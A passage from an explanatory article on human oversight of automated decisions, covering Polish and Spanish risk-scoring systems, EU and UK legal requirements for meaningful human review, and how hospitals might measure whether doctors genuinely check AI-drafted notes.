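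The labour ministry wanted the profile to be advice, but it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions. A low override rate would be a warning sign for the first aim but a success for the second. The ministry also worried about gaming and advised clerks to hide the questionnaire from the people they interviewed, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. After the campaign group Panoptykon obtained and published the questions and scoring rules, some unemployed people used them to influence their profiles.

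Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The government then withdrew the system. The override rate was not the legal reason it ended. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the grounds as procedural.

In Spain, the VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Police use the estimate to decide how much protection she gets, and officers can raise the risk level if they think it is too low. The Eticas Foundation, which carried out an external audit of VioGén in 2022, reported that officers kept the computed level in about 95% of cases.

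Officers can formally overrule the software, which is the usual defence of such systems, but the 95% acceptance rate doesn't show whether they did so when they should have. If the software underestimated the risk in 20% of cases, officers corrected at most a quarter of those, whereas they could have corrected all of them if it did so in only 3%. The true error rate is hard to measure because police protection may prevent the attack that would have shown a high estimate to be right.

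Spanish officers changed about five times as large a share of results as Polish clerks did. They weren't necessarily five times as careful, because the two systems may have had very different error rates, and changing a result may have been easier in one of them.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may therefore need to show that a person was really involved in the decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a "token gesture" is not enough. That person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

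Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into the law itself. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override the output. The systems must also log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify both people.

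Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation should check the amended text before relying on these dates.

None of these laws sets a minimum review time or a target override rate. The closest official guidance, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, predates the 2025 Act. It treats how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output as a key part of monitoring. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

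The guidance is right to combine the two conditions, because reviewers can be expected to agree often when the output is good. It also sets no threshold for agreement. A legal minimum for overrides would be a rejection quota, and organisations could meet it by overturning a few sound decisions.

### The case for and against monitoring individuals

The main argument for monitoring individuals is accountability. A doctor who signs a note takes responsibility for it, and her patients may reasonably expect the hospital to notice if she approves every long note within four seconds. Logs could reveal that habit before it harms anyone, while a complaint or lawsuit comes afterwards. Logs can also protect a careful reviewer. If an error later harms a patient, the log may show that the doctor opened the prescription and checked the dose.

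Hospitals keep audit logs mainly to know who has opened which record, and staff may object when the same data are used to score their performance. Data protection law in the EU and Britain requires employers to tell workers about such monitoring, have a lawful reason for it and collect no more than they need. The EU's AI Act also lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers among its high-risk uses, which would complicate using AI to score reviewers.

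Activity measures can record work as inactivity. In December 2024, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring of its staff. The company's software treated several minutes without keyboard or mouse use as inactivity, and the company could deduct that time from pay. The CNIL objected that employees might be working during those minutes, for example in a meeting or on the phone. The same measure would count a reviewer as inactive while they read a note without touching the mouse.

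*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) found that electronic monitoring increases stress, and found no evidence that it improves performance. The research covers many kinds of job, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for people who review AI drafts. But the case of the Polish clerks suggests that closer supervision could make reviewers accept more errors if they fear having to justify each change.

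Individual scores can also penalise the wrong people. If the minimum time for a 203-word note is 60 seconds, a doctor who reads 300 words a minute would fail even if she read every word, because she would finish in 41 seconds.

Judging reviewers by acceptance rates is unfair to those who receive better drafts. In the following invented example, two doctors both catch 80% of errors and restyle 10% of drafts, but the software works much better in one doctor's specialty than in the other's.

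| | Draft error rate | Acceptance rate | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with better drafts | 2% | 88.6% | 4 |
| Doctor with worse drafts | 20% | 75.6% | 40 |

A manager who treated a high acceptance rate as a warning sign would question the first doctor, even though the two doctors are equally careful and ten times as many errors get past the second. The manager should instead improve the second doctor's software.

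### Individual scores and team samples

A team-level sample avoids many of these problems. The hospital picks signed notes at random, has a second person check the drafts against the recordings, and reports one detection rate for the whole team. Reviewers can't raise that rate by leaving notes open or changing punctuation, because it depends on the errors that remain.

The team figure is also far more precise than the figures for individual doctors. Suppose a hospital checks 20 notes from each of 20 doctors and finds that 10% of the 400 drafts had an error. If the doctors caught 30 of those 40 faulty drafts, *d* is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 86%. Each doctor had only two faulty drafts on average. For a doctor who caught one of two, the interval runs from 9% to 91%, which is too wide to support a judgment about that doctor.

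Acting on such small numbers would produce false accusations. If every doctor caught 75% of errors and each reviewed two faulty drafts, a doctor would miss both about 6% of the time. With 20 doctors, the hospital would single out more than one per round on average, even though all were equally accurate.

A team sample can hide one person who has stopped checking. If 19 doctors each catch 80% of errors and the twentieth catches none, the team's rate is 76% instead of 80%, a drop well within the uncertainty of a sample this size. Checking more of every doctor's notes would eventually expose the one who had stopped, but it would take a lot of a second person's time.

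Dwell times can help find that doctor if the hospital uses them only for clear cases. It could look for people who repeatedly sign long notes faster than anyone can read, and ignore all other differences in speed. Before drawing any conclusion, it would ask the doctor how she reviews, since she may read her notes on a phone that the log doesn't cover. If she has no such explanation, a second person could check a larger sample of her signed notes, and the hospital would judge her by the errors she missed rather than by her speed.
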